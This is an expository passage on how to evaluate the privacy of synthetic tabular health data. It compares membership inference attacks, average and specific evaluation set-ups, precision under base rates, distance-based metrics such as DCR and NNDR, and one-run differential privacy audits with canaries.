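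Attacks on generators can also share one set of shadow models between targets, as LiRA does. Golob and colleagues changed TAPAS so that each target was in a different half of the same 500 shadow datasets, which let one set of generators serve all the targets. Unlike with LiRA, the attacker still needs a separate classifier for each target, to learn how the counts of matching rows relate to that person's membership, but this takes little computation. In one test on Private-GSD with 10,000 records, producing 500 shadow datasets took 387 days of processor time, and the rest of the attack took 19 minutes.

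Sharing datasets among targets probably makes the attack slightly less precise. Stadler and colleagues compare the same 1,000 records with and without the target, whereas in shared datasets the presence of the other targets also varies. With 32 targets among 1,000 records, this extra variation should be small.

The attacker needs many shadow generators because each synthetic dataset is a single training example and the classifier has to learn from hundreds of counts, while LiRA only has to fit two curves to one number per model. Golob and colleagues found that TAPAS was clearly more accurate with 500 shadow datasets than with 50, but only slightly more accurate with 4,000 than with 500. The attack therefore seems to need hundreds of runs, but may not need thousands.

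An auditor also needs test generators to measure how often the attack succeeds. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 for each target, half trained on the real dataset and half on the same dataset with the target replaced by another person's record. The first half can be reused for every target, but the second half has to be trained again for each one. Yao and colleagues targeted only the 100 records with the highest vulnerability scores.

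Using 75,000 records is partly a choice, since Meeus and colleagues used only 15,000 on the Adult data with the same training set size. But the attacker needs several times as many records as the generator trains on, because shadow datasets drawn from a small pool would be nearly identical. A hospital with 5,000 patients could therefore train its test generators on only a few hundred of them, and generators trained on so few records usually leak more than the one it plans to release.

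## Whose risk a success rate describes

An attack's success rate is an average over many rounds, so its meaning depends on what the evaluator changes between rounds and whom they attack. On census data, BayNet looked nearly safe when Meeus and colleagues attacked random people, but unsafe when they attacked the most vulnerable. A hospital that saw only the first result might well publish its synthetic data.

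### Four versions of the game

Ye and colleagues distinguish membership games by what the evaluator holds fixed across rounds.

| Fixed in every round | New in every round | What the success rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Target, other records, training run | The training method, averaged over people and datasets |
| The trained model | Target | One model, averaged over the people tested |
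| The target | Other records, training run | One person, averaged over the datasets she might have been in |
| The target and the other records | Training run | One person in one dataset |

A researcher who compares training methods can reasonably let everything vary. A company that has already released a model will want to keep the model fixed, as Ward and colleagues did in their benchmarks. Stadler and colleagues fix the target in their membership game. Houssiau and colleagues fixed both the target and the other 499 records when they attacked MST. If the evaluator also chooses the target and the other records to be as revealing as possible, the game comes close to the worst case that differential privacy covers. Auditors use this version of the game to test differentially private algorithms.

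The choice of game also affects which attack looks good. Ye and colleagues point out that an attack that uses shadow models to set one threshold for everybody is tuned to detect a random member of a random model. It relies on whatever signal most members share, which is why its success follows overfitting so closely. Some people are exposed for other reasons. Among records that some attacks on classifiers detected and others missed, Ye and colleagues found groups on which their strongest attack had an AUC as high as 0.984.

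### The same patient in other datasets

The hospital will publish synthetic data made from its one dataset. But the usual game for a fixed target estimates her risk over hundreds of datasets that the hospital does not have. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin et al.) measures how much this matters.

They call the usual method the average set-up. The evaluator draws 1,000 datasets from a large pool of real records, puts the target into half of them, trains a generator on each and runs the attack. In their specific set-up, the evaluator trains 500 generators on the hospital's actual dataset and 500 on copies in which another person, chosen at random each time, replaces the target. Only the choice of that person and the randomness of training change between rounds. Some randomness has to remain, because otherwise the attack would either succeed or fail and there would be no rate to report.

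Guépin and colleagues used the same attack in both set-ups, based on counting queries and trained on 1,000 shadow datasets drawn from separate records. They applied it to all 1,000 people in a dataset drawn from Adult and to 100 random people in a census dataset of the same size. They called a person high-risk if the AUC in the specific set-up was above 0.8, and counted that person as missed if the AUC in the average set-up was 0.8 or less.

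| Dataset and generator | High-risk people missed | Typical error in the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, Synthpop | 94% | 0.07 |
| Adult, BayNet | 73% | 0.05 |
| UK census, Synthpop | 94% | 0.14 |
| UK census, BayNet | 67% | 0.04 |

Defining high risk by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, with a cut-off of 60%, gave similar results. The average set-up missed between 63% and 93% of high-risk people.

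A miss rate of 94% can sound worse than it is, since someone with an AUC of 0.81 in the specific set-up and 0.79 in the average one counts as missed. For Synthpop on Adult, the two estimates differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of people, and by at most 0.26. In a sample of 500 people, the mean AUC was almost the same in the average set-up (0.600) and the specific one (0.601), but the standard deviation between people was 0.060 in the average set-up and 0.092 in the specific one. If both sets of AUCs followed bell curves, about 15 people in 1,000 would be above 0.8 in the specific set-up and fewer than one in the average set-up. The miss rate is so high mainly because averaging pulls almost everybody's AUC below the cut-off.

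### Why averaging hides outliers

A person is an outlier only in relation to the other people in the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 in the population resembles a 97-year-old woman with a rare diagnosis. In datasets of 1,000 patients that include her, the number of other patients like her varies by chance from one dataset to the next, and her exposure to membership inference varies with it.

| Similar patients among the other 999 | Share of possible datasets | AUC of the attack on her |
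|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.90 |
| One | 37% | 0.70 |
| Two | 18% | 0.60 |
| Three or more | 8% | 0.55 |

Her average AUC is about 0.74, so an evaluator with a cut-off of 0.8 would call her safe. Yet she is highly exposed in more than a third of the possible datasets, and the hospital can check whether its own dataset is one of them. If the hospital happens to have treated three similar patients, averaging instead makes her look more exposed than she is.

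Guépin and colleagues checked whether the average set-up gives the mean of a person's specific risks. They proved that if it does, the correlation between the two estimates across people should equal the ratio of their standard deviations. For Synthpop on Adult, the correlation was 0.65 and the ratio 0.63. For BayNet on Adult, both were 0.85. The two values were also fairly close for the other combinations of generator and dataset they tested.

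The ratio also gives a rough idea of how much a person's risk depends on their own record. Squaring 0.63 gives 0.40, so under Synthpop about 40% of the variation in risk between people comes from their own records, whatever dataset they are in. Most of the rest depends on who else is in the data. Under BayNet, people's own records account for about 72% of the variation, and fewer high-risk people were missed.

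Larger datasets may narrow the gap. When Guépin and colleagues ran LiRA on an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures, the average set-up missed 40% of high-risk records, a lower share than for any of the generators, which had 1,000 training records each. They suggest that a record unusual in one large sample is likely to be unusual in another. The evidence is thin, because the classifier differed from the generators in much more than training set size, and the researchers lacked the computing power to study dataset size systematically.

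For a hospital deciding whether to publish a particular file, the specific set-up seems clearly better. It also needs less data for the evaluation, because the hospital's own dataset replaces a large pool (15,222 records for Adult), though training the attack still took another 30,000 records. The average set-up remains useful to a software supplier that wants to know how much risk its generator will pose to people in datasets the supplier has not seen.

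### An attacker who knows the other records

The gap between the set-ups is much larger when the attacker knows more. Guépin and colleagues gave an attacker the whole Adult dataset except for whether the target was in it, which is roughly what differential privacy assumes. In the average set-up, the corresponding attacker had the datasets that the evaluator used for testing. The table gives the mean AUC over the same 500 people.

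| What the attacker knows | Average set-up | Specific set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records from the same population | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| The other records in the data | 0.636 | 0.792 |

In the specific set-up, the attacker can learn what synthetic data made from these 999 people looks like with and without the target. In the average set-up, the attacker needs one rule that works for hundreds of different datasets, and the differences between the datasets hide most of the effect of one record. An evaluator who used the average set-up would conclude that knowing the other patients hardly helps the attacker.

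Few real attackers know 999 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Guépin and colleagues accept this but expect future attacks to use partial knowledge, such as what the released file reveals about the other records. Differential privacy limits what an attacker who knows every other record can learn, so a low success rate in the average set-up, even for a strong attack, does not show that the real ε is much smaller than the stated one.

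### Which people to attack

Even in the specific set-up, the evaluator has to choose whose records to test. Stadler and colleagues picked outliers by hand, and Meeus and colleagues picked records far from their nearest neighbours, largely for a practical reason. Each target needs its own attack, which takes a lot of computation, so an evaluator who can run only ten should target the people most likely to be exposed. If those ten are well protected, that is some reassurance about the rest, and if they are exposed, the hospital has found a problem that testing ten random patients would probably have missed.

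By contrast, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, recommend that evaluators calculate risk on all records rather than on a "pre-selected subset" of vulnerable ones. They convened a panel of privacy experts, who rated proposed statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) over three rounds. This statement received a median score of 5.

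The panel argues that nobody knows in advance who is most exposed. A person can have a rare age and postcode but a very common diagnosis, so an attacker who finds her learns little. An evaluator who tests only the supposed outliers may therefore miss people at higher risk, and can find the highest risk only by scoring everyone. This argument mostly concerns attribute inference, where the value of the unknown column matters. For membership inference, choosing targets by Meeus and colleagues' vulnerability score did beat choosing them at random, but only on average over ten records, which doesn't show that the ten included the most exposed person. Stadler and colleagues' results support the panel, because the most exposed of their targets changed when the attacker switched from one set of features to another.

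Scoring everyone takes a lot of computation when the attack needs shadow generators. Guépin and colleagues needed 1.2 hours of processor time per person for Synthpop on Adult and 2.5 hours for BayNet, including the evaluation in both set-ups. That comes to 50 and 104 days for all 1,000 people. Computation is much less of a problem for attacks such as DOMIAS, which fit their models once and can then score any number of people.

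Scoring everyone also creates a statistical problem. If ten people have an AUC of 0.95 and the other 990 have 0.52, the mean is 0.524, so reporting the mean hides the ten again. The maximum is usually an overestimate, because it is the highest of 1,000 noisy estimates. Guépin and colleagues used 1,000 test generators per person, which kept the noise in each AUC to about 0.01. Using 100 would save time, but the highest AUC among 1,000 people would then be about 0.69 even if every attack were pure guessing.

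The two positions can be combined. A hospital could score everyone with an attack that needs little compute, run a more compute-intensive attack on the people who rank highest and on a random sample of the others, and then measure the worst cases again with new test generators. The random sample would show whether the ranking misses many exposed people, though the sample could easily miss a single exposed person.

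### How often an accusation is correct

So far the evaluator has tested equal numbers of members and non-members. A real attacker's candidates may include very few members, which makes a positive result less likely to be correct. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the attacker tries it on 10,000 people.

| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accusations that are correct |
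|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The share of correct accusations is called the precision. If π is the share of members among the candidates (the base rate),

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Put another way, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 10 here. Differential privacy limits that ratio to e^ε if we ignore the small δ. With ε = 1 and one member per hundred candidates, no attack can make accusations that are right more than 2.7% of the time.

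The base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. If the hospital drew its 1,000 patients at random from 100,000, and the attacker knows only that a neighbour is one of the 100,000, the base rate is 1%. If the attacker also knows that she was admitted in the one month the file covers, the base rate could be close to 100%, and the attacker hardly needs the synthetic data. A precision of 9% is too low to prove anything about her, but it is still nine times the 1% base rate, and an insurer that wants to avoid expensive customers might act on it.

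### The partitioning test

Health researchers often use a simpler test that needs no shadow generators. The data holder, who has all the real records, runs it before release.

1. The data holder splits the real records into a training set and a holdout set, and trains the generator on the training set only.
2. The data holder builds an attack set in which a share t of the records comes from the training set and the rest from the holdout set.
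3. For each record in the attack set, the data holder finds the closest synthetic row and counts the columns on which the two differ. This count is the Hamming distance.
4. If the distance is at most some number h, the test labels the record a member.
5. The data holder compares the labels with the truth.

Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, used a version of this on US cancer records, with 1,000 records from the training set and 1,000 others, so t was 0.5, which was the usual choice. *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, by Khaled El Emam, Lucy Mosquera and Xi Fang, shows that this choice usually gives the wrong answer. If the real dataset has n people from a population of N, and the attacker draws targets from the same population, a share n/N of the targets will be members on average, so the data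 holder should set t to n/N.

They confirmed this by simulation. They treated each of four health datasets as a whole population, trained generators on 5,000 to 25,000 records from it, and let an attacker test 1,000 people drawn from the population. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members found (the recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

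For hospital discharges in Washington state, with a generator trained on about 12% of the population, the simulated attacker scored 0.340 and the partitioning test scored 0.334 when t was set to n/N. With other values of t, the test's score could be far too high or too low.

Some of this agreement is uninformative. The test counted a match whenever the closest synthetic row differed in at most five columns, but the Ontario COVID-19 dataset has only six. A record therefore matched if any synthetic row shared its value in at least one column, which must have been true of nearly every record. The F1 scores on that dataset are almost the same as an attacker would get by labeling every record a member, so they don't measure how well the generator protects people.

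### Correcting for a naive guess

The F1 score rises with the base rate even if the attack stays the same, so a score of 0.3 may be alarming for one dataset and trivial for another. *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* compares it with an attacker who ignores the synthetic data and accuses everyone. This attacker finds all the members and has a precision of n/N, which gives

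F_naive = 2(n/N) / (1 + n/N).

The corrected score measures how far the attack gets from there towards a perfect score:

M = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive).

The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues endorsed the statement that evaluators should report F1 relative to a guess, with a median score of 5. El Emam is an author of both papers, but the point about base rates does not depend on who makes it. The AUC does not need this correction, because a guess scores 0.5 at any base rate.

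The correction also has a weakness, which appears when we apply it to the attack with a 10% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Naive F1 | Corrected score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 0.18 | 0.67 | −1.46 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The corrected score is lowest where the attacker's accusations are most reliable. At a base rate of 50%, the naive attacker gets a high F1 by accusing everyone, which finds every member even though half the accusations are wrong. The real attack scores lower because it finds only a tenth of the members. Pilgram and colleagues note that F1 weights precision and recall equally, and that precision should count for more if false accusations harm the attacker.

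This weakness affects the published results. El Emam and his co-authors applied the test to seven cancer trials and got corrected scores from −1.42 to 0.05. They interpret a negative score to mean that an attacker using the synthetic data does worse than naive guessing. The −1.42 came from a trial with 773 patients in an assumed population of 1,310, and it corresponds to an F1 of about 0.38. An attacker who accused a random 28% of the population would get that score, but so would one who identified 23% of the trial's patients with no false accusations, a difference that would matter a great deal to those patients.

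The choice of N causes a related problem. For the trials, the population consisted of participants in similar trials from the same period and overlapping regions. Where N is uncertain, the paper advises a low estimate, saying that this overstates the risk. A low estimate does overstate the risk as measured by the uncorrected F1 score, but M can understate it. In the table, a hospital with 1,000 patients that assumed a population of 10,000 instead of 100,000 would lower its corrected score from 0.08 to −0.02.

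### The 0.2 threshold

El Emam and his co-authors took their cut-off from earlier work on synthetic medical data, which had accepted a 20% improvement over a naive baseline. A release passes if M is at most 0.2. All four simulated populations passed, although the Washington data came close to failing. With 25,000 training records and a generator based on decision trees, the F1 for the Washington data was 0.456, which corresponds to an M of about 0.19.

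The panel's median score for 0.2 as a reference value was 3, and under its rules the result counted as a consensus on uncertainty. The statement proposing 0.2 was the only one of the eleven in the final round that the panel did not endorse. Pilgram and colleagues explain that a threshold should depend on how sensitive the data is, how much harm disclosure could do and what the patients agreed to. They also say there are too few precedents to base one on.

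A calculation supports the panel's caution. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients come from a population of 100,000, and an attacker can identify 120 of them with certainty and nobody else. The attacker's F1 is 0.214, the naive F1 is 0.020, and M is 0.198, so the release passes. The score is an average over everyone in the attack set and, according to the paper, does not cover the worst case.

The cut-off matters more if developers tune their generators to it. El Emam and his co-authors propose a training objective that counts the usefulness of the synthetic data in full when M is at most 0.2 and reduces it only above that. This objective gives a developer no reason to prefer a generator that scores 0.02 over an equally useful one that scores 0.19.

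## Distance checks used in place of attacks

Vendors of synthetic data software can't train thousands of shadow generators for every file their customers make, so most measure how close the synthetic rows are to the real ones instead. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed the public documentation of twelve vendors. Nine used at least one of three distance measures, and the other three deleted synthetic rows that came too close to real ones. Five of the twelve did not offer differential privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) point out that the European Commission used the same distance measures to assess synthetic records of cancer patients, and that several recent papers on diffusion models offer no other evidence of privacy.

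### Three measures and a pass rule

The distance to closest record (DCR) of a synthetic row s, for a training set T, is

DCR(s) = min dist(s, x) over all x in T,

where dist usually adds the number of categorical columns that differ to the ordinary straight-line distance on the numeric ones. The nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides the distance to the nearest training record by the distance to the second nearest:

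NNDR(s) = d₁ / d₂.

The identical match share (IMS) is the proportion of synthetic rows that exactly match a training record. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the vendor Gretel, explains that DCR is meant to catch real records that somebody has altered slightly and presented as synthetic, and that a low NNDR suggests a row is close to an outlier. A row next to an isolated patient has a ratio near 0 because there is no second patient nearby.

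These numbers mean little without a comparison, since a table with few columns contains many similar rows anyway. The data holder therefore computes them for holdout data too, and a synthetic dataset passes if

5th percentile of DCR (synthetic to training) ≥ 5th percentile of DCR (holdout to training).

The rule for NNDR is the same. For IMS, the synthetic data must not match the training data more often than the holdout data does. Vendors combine the tests in different ways, and the strictest version requires a dataset to pass all three.

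Take a training set of four patients, described by age and days in hospital: (30, 2), (50, 5), (70, 8) and (97, 40). The distance between two patients is the difference in age plus the difference in days.

| Record | Distance to nearest training record | Distance to second nearest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout (32, 3) | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Holdout (46, 4) | 5 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Holdout (60, 6) | 11 | 12 | 0.92 |
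| Holdout (74, 10) | 6 | 29 | 0.21 |
| Synthetic (35, 3) | 6 | 17 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic (57, 6) | 8 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Synthetic (66, 8) | 4 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Synthetic (96, 39) | 2 | 57 | 0.04 |

With so few rows, the smallest value serves as the 5th percentile. The synthetic data passes the IMS test because no row is an exact match. It fails the other two tests (2 against 3, and 0.04 against 0.15) because of the near-copy of the 97-year-old's row.

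In a file of 1,000 rows, the DCR test would probably miss the same near-copy. The 5th percentile is then the 50th smallest distance, so the file passes as long as fewer than 50 rows are closer to the training data than the holdout's 5th percentile, no matter how close those rows are.

### The holdout share test

In *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, Platzer and Reutterer (2021) make the best argument for distance checks. Platzer works for MOSTLY AI, another vendor. They split the real records in half, train the generator on one half and hold out the other. For each synthetic row, they check which half contains the nearest real record, and split ties evenly. If the generator has learned only general patterns, about 50% of the rows should be closer to the training half.

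The test needs one synthetic dataset and no knowledge of the generator, whereas checking a claim of differential privacy means inspecting the algorithm and its code. The holdout records also serve as a control group. The generator has never seen them, so it can't systematically produce rows closer to them to offset rows copied from the training data. Platzer and Reutterer add that exact matches prove little by themselves, because two real patients can have identical records and realistic synthetic data should therefore contain some matches.

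The study ran seven generators on four public datasets and drew 50,000 synthetic rows each time. For comparison, it made altered copies of the training data, in which each value had a fixed chance of being swapped for another record's value.

| Synthetic data | Share of rows closer to the training half |
|---|---|
| Six of the generators | 49.5% to 52.4% |
| Synthpop | 58.0% to 59.7% |
| Copies with 10% of values swapped | 94.3% to 99.4% |
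| Copies with 50% of values swapped | 59.2% to 90.1% |

The test clearly detects disguised copies, and its result for Synthpop agrees with the attacks of Meeus and colleagues, who found that Synthpop exposed even randomly chosen people in census data. But Platzer and Reutterer set no limit for what counts as close to 50%. The 52.4% came from a dataset of online shoppers, where about 1,200 more rows than expected were closer to the training half.

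The share is also an average over all rows, so a few copies barely change it. If 30 of the hospital's 1,000 synthetic rows were near-copies of its most unusual patients and the rest were harmless, the expected share would be 51.5%. Chance moves the share by about 1.6 points in a file of that size, so it would take roughly 60 near-copies to stand out from chance variation. In the four-patient example, the share is exactly 50% because two of the four synthetic rows are closer to the training records and two to the holdout records, even though one row is nearly a copy.

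Scassola and colleagues use a version that counts people instead of synthetic rows. For each training record, they check whether the nearest synthetic row is closer than the nearest holdout record, and they treat it as a leak if this is true for well over 50% of records. This stops a common type of synthetic row from dominating the result, but the result is still an average over everyone in the training data.

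### Datasets that pass and still leak

Yao and colleagues checked whether datasets that pass these tests also withstand membership attacks. They trained three older generators (one that draws each column independently, BayNet and CTGAN) on each of three datasets (Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and the UK census). For each of the nine combinations, they used shadow generators and counting queries to attack the 100 records with the highest vulnerability scores.

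In seven of the nine set-ups, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. In the other two, which both used BayNet, 12% of the census datasets and 0.4% of the bank datasets failed at least one. In most set-ups, the attack still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a large share of the targets, and above 0.8 for some. On the census data, it worked equally well with or without the failing datasets, so discarding them would not have protected the targets.

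To check whether only outliers were at risk, Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 people in the training set they had drawn from Adult for BayNet. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200, although every dataset had passed the distance checks. With 1,000 test generators per person, chance would almost never produce such values. The checks used the 5th percentile, but every dataset also passed at every other percentile up to the 10th.

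Yao and colleagues found similar results for diffusion models. They trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM models, and all twenty synthetic datasets passed the DCR test. With access to the weights, the attack that won the MIDST competition identified more than 20% of the members for each of the ten TabDDPM models, with no false positives. Without the weights, it identified more than 5% on most of the datasets.

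Many papers rank generators by average DCR and treat a larger distance as better protection, which implies that attacks should do worse as the distance grows. Across the diffusion models, the correlation between average distance and attack success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, so if anything, attacks did better on datasets farther from the training data. However, each correlation is based on only ten datasets, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

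Yao and colleagues also found no correlation across individual targets in the Adult data under BayNet. This was almost inevitable, because the datasets used to attack different people came from nearly the same 1,000 training records and their average distances could hardly differ. The result shows that one number for a whole dataset can't identify who is exposed, but it doesn't settle whether the average distance can rank generators.

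### A leak in one column

The most exposed person in the nine set-ups was in the Adult data, where the attack on CTGAN reached an AUC of 0.94. This person was the only one in the data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced after training on the record, and in none of those it produced without it. An attacker who knew that nobody else had this value could infer whether the record was in the training data by searching the synthetic dataset for it, with an advantage of 0.92.

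All of these datasets passed every test. Adult has 15 columns, and a distance gives each about the same weight, so one revealing value hardly changes the distance. The synthetic rows with the rare country were not the closest to the target. The hospital could add a check for values that only one patient has, but other leaks come from combinations of columns or from quirks of a particular generator. An attack that trains on shadow datasets can learn such patterns, whereas a distance check measures only the pattern its designer chose.

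Ganev and De Cristofaro built more extreme examples by hand. In one, the "synthetic" data is an exact copy of the holdout data. It passes all three tests because the two sets of distances are identical, yet it publishes half of the real records. A generator would not produce such a file because it never sees the holdout data, so the example is mainly an argument against treating a pass as proof of privacy. The share test gives a value near 0% here, which anyone expecting 50% would question, but Steier and colleagues read any share of 50% or less as a sign that the data reveals nothing about who was in the training set.

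In another example, the file contains every outlier in the training data, very slightly altered, and many copies of one ordinary point. These copies outnumber the outliers so heavily that they determine the 5th percentile.

Deleting synthetic rows that are too close to training records can increase the privacy risk. Platzer and Reutterer warn that if a generator would normally produce a certain record and the record never appears in a very large file, its absence shows that it was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this with two-column data, where filtering left visible holes around the outliers. The effect is much weaker in tables with many columns, unless the attacker already has a particular record in mind.

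### When users can see the scores

Some vendors let customers run the tests on any file and see the exact scores. The scores come from the training data with no added noise, so they can reveal who is in it. Ganev and De Cristofaro's attack takes two queries. The attacker submits a synthetic dataset and notes the number of exact matches, then adds the target record and submits it again. If the number rises, the target is in the training data. The attack was right every time against five generators and took less than a second, while older attacks on the same target had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95.

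An attacker can also reconstruct records without already knowing them. The attacker submits a guessed record along with many copies of a row whose distance is already known, and uses the score to work out how far the guess is from the nearest real record. The attacker then changes one column at a time, keeping the changes that reduce the distance, until it reaches zero. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in this way. Differentially private training did not help, because the leak came from the scores and not from the generator. On a small version of Adult, they still recovered more than 95% of the outliers when the generator had ε = 0.1.

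The attack depends on repeated access. With one synthetic dataset and one set of scores, it recovered none of the outliers in the larger datasets and 8% to 17% of those in the small one, where at least two thirds of its guesses were wrong. A platform that scores any file a user uploads therefore reveals much more through the test than a hospital that posts one file and says that it passed. Adding noise to the scores would use up some of the privacy budget each time, and hiding them would force customers to take the vendor's word. Ganev did this work while employed by Hazy, a vendor that offered differential privacy alongside a distance test.

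### What a distance check can still catch

The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues recommended against using similarity measures on their own to report privacy, with a median score of 4 out of 5. Unlike those of Yao and colleagues, its reasons also cover cases in which a short distance overstates the risk. A synthetic row can be close to a real record that was never easy to identify. It can also match a patient on age and postcode but have the wrong diagnosis. One row may also be the closest to several patients, which the measures usually ignore. The recommendation doesn't cover distances used within a membership test, such as the partitioning test.

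The best evidence for distance checks comes from Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. Several of them work for Aindo, a vendor that has used NNDR. They created leaks and checked whether each measure responded. When they mixed a growing share of the training records into a file of other real records, the DCR and IMS scores rose in step, from about 0 to 1. When they overtrained RealTabFormer until its error on new data was twice its best value, the DCR score rose from about 0 to around 0.5 on all three datasets. Removing outliers from the training data weakened DOMIAS considerably, but DCR still detected overtraining. DCR also varied less between runs than most attacks. It took 7 to 135 seconds per dataset, compared with more than an hour and a half for the slowest attribute inference attack, although DOMIAS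 was faster still.

These were large leaks, and the smallest planted one copied a fifth of the training set. The comparison also left out attacks with shadow generators, which were the ones that succeeded against the datasets of Yao and colleagues. With ordinary training, nearly all the DCR scores were close to 0. Synthpop scored 0.0002 on Adult, even though it had scored 58% on the same data in the share test of Platzer and Reutterer. The score of Plasencia Palacios and colleagues counts only synthetic rows that are closer than the nearest 2% of real ones, so it may miss a slight shift of most rows towards the training data.

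A distance check is therefore useful mainly when a dataset fails it. In a minute or two, it can catch a generator that copies its training data on a large scale, training that went on far too long, or real rows included in the release by mistake. Passing the check is only weak evidence that unusual patients are protected.

*CoRTeC* (2026), which describes a differentially private way to release tables, uses a distance check alongside four membership attacks. It compares each synthetic row's distance to 6,513 training records with its distance to the same number of test records. The sets are the same size because a larger one would contain closer neighbours by chance. The paper also includes a positive control, a fake release of 900 random training rows and 200 of the members under test, to confirm that the attacks can detect copying. A hospital could test its distance check in the same way,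 by adding near-copies of a few unusual patients' records to a trial file and counting how many it takes for the file to fail.

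## Audits that test many records against a control group

An attack with shadow generators needs hundreds of training runs to test one patient, while a distance check needs only one run but doesn't simulate an attacker. Several newer audits are a compromise between these methods. They test many records at once for membership in the training data and train the generator only once or twice. The auditor flips a coin for each record, rather than one per training run as in the usual membership game, and the records left out of the training data form a control group.

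Many of these audits report a lower bound on ε. Differential privacy limits an attack's true positive rate to e^ε times its false positive rate (ignoring the small δ), and the same inequality turned round gives

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate).

An attack that finds 10% of members at a false positive rate of 1% therefore shows that ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If a software supplier had promised the hospital ε = 1, that promise would be false.

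This assumes the auditor knows both rates exactly. An auditor who estimates them from a limited number of records must allow for sampling error, which lowers the bound. The table uses a common, cautious method that sets a separate confidence limit for each rate.

| Members and non-members tested | Members and non-members flagged | Lower bound on ε, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 10 and 1 | 0 |
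| 1,000 of each | 100 and 10 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 of each | 1,000 and 100 | 2.0 |

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which normally requires a new training run for each test. Some auditors had saved time by testing many records against a single model, but the results for those records all depend on the same run, and nobody had proved that the resulting bounds were valid.

### One training run

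Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) supplied the proof in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. Their audit uses canaries, records that the auditor adds to the training data to see whether their presence can be detected.

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, say 1,000, and flips a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data, and tails leaves it out.
2. The auditor trains the model once, on the chosen canaries and any number of ordinary records.
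3. The auditor gives every canary a membership score.
4. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on ε.

The last step works because the coin makes the odds even before training. Under differential privacy, the trained model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, even for someone who knows how all the other coins landed. So the chance that any one guess is correct is at most

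e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses behaves no better than the number of heads from a coin with that bias, apart from a small correction for δ. A count that such a coin would almost never reach rules out that value of ε.

Suppose the auditor guesses about 100 of 1,000 canaries, skipping the uncertain ones, and 90 guesses are correct. The estimate of epsilon is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.6. If the auditor had guessed about all 1,000 canaries and been right about 600, the lower bound would be only 0.3.

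Steinke and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits how far each record can move the model at every step and adds random noise. The researchers used 5,000 canaries with the CIFAR-10 photographs. For models with a proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

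The auditor in these tests was very powerful because she saw the model after every training step and could insert artificial updates that no real record would cause. Steinke and colleagues also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this makes the 95% confidence level somewhat optimistic.

### Leaks that a single run can miss

The lower bounds are well below the proven values, and a better attack would close only part of the gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) proved in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that there are leaks that no audit of this kind can detect. They illustrate this with three simple procedures that have no privacy protection, so ε is infinite.

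The Name and Shame algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. An auditor with 1,000 canaries can be certain that one of them was in the data, but has to guess about the other 999. One correct answer does not prove a leak, since a coin flip would be right half the time, and accuracy falls towards 50% as the auditor guesses on more canaries.

The All or Nothing procedure publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, an audit that runs the procedure once has a 99% chance of finding no leak. Any method that runs it only a few times has this problem.

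The XOR mechanism publishes whether a column of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Anyone who knows all the values but one can work out the last, and differential privacy protects against such an attacker. In a one-run audit, however, the auditor randomises all the values and doesn't know the others when guessing one. With more than two records, the best possible guess is right half the time. Keinan and colleagues call this interference and consider it the main obstacle to one-run audits.

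Interference probably matters for synthetic tables, because many generators work from counts and averages. Suppose the hospital adds twenty canaries with the same rare diagnosis, and about ten end up in the training data. The synthetic file may show fairly accurately how many were included, but it reveals almost nothing about which ones. Keinan and colleagues show that for a single count over many records, the auditor's accuracy approaches 50%.

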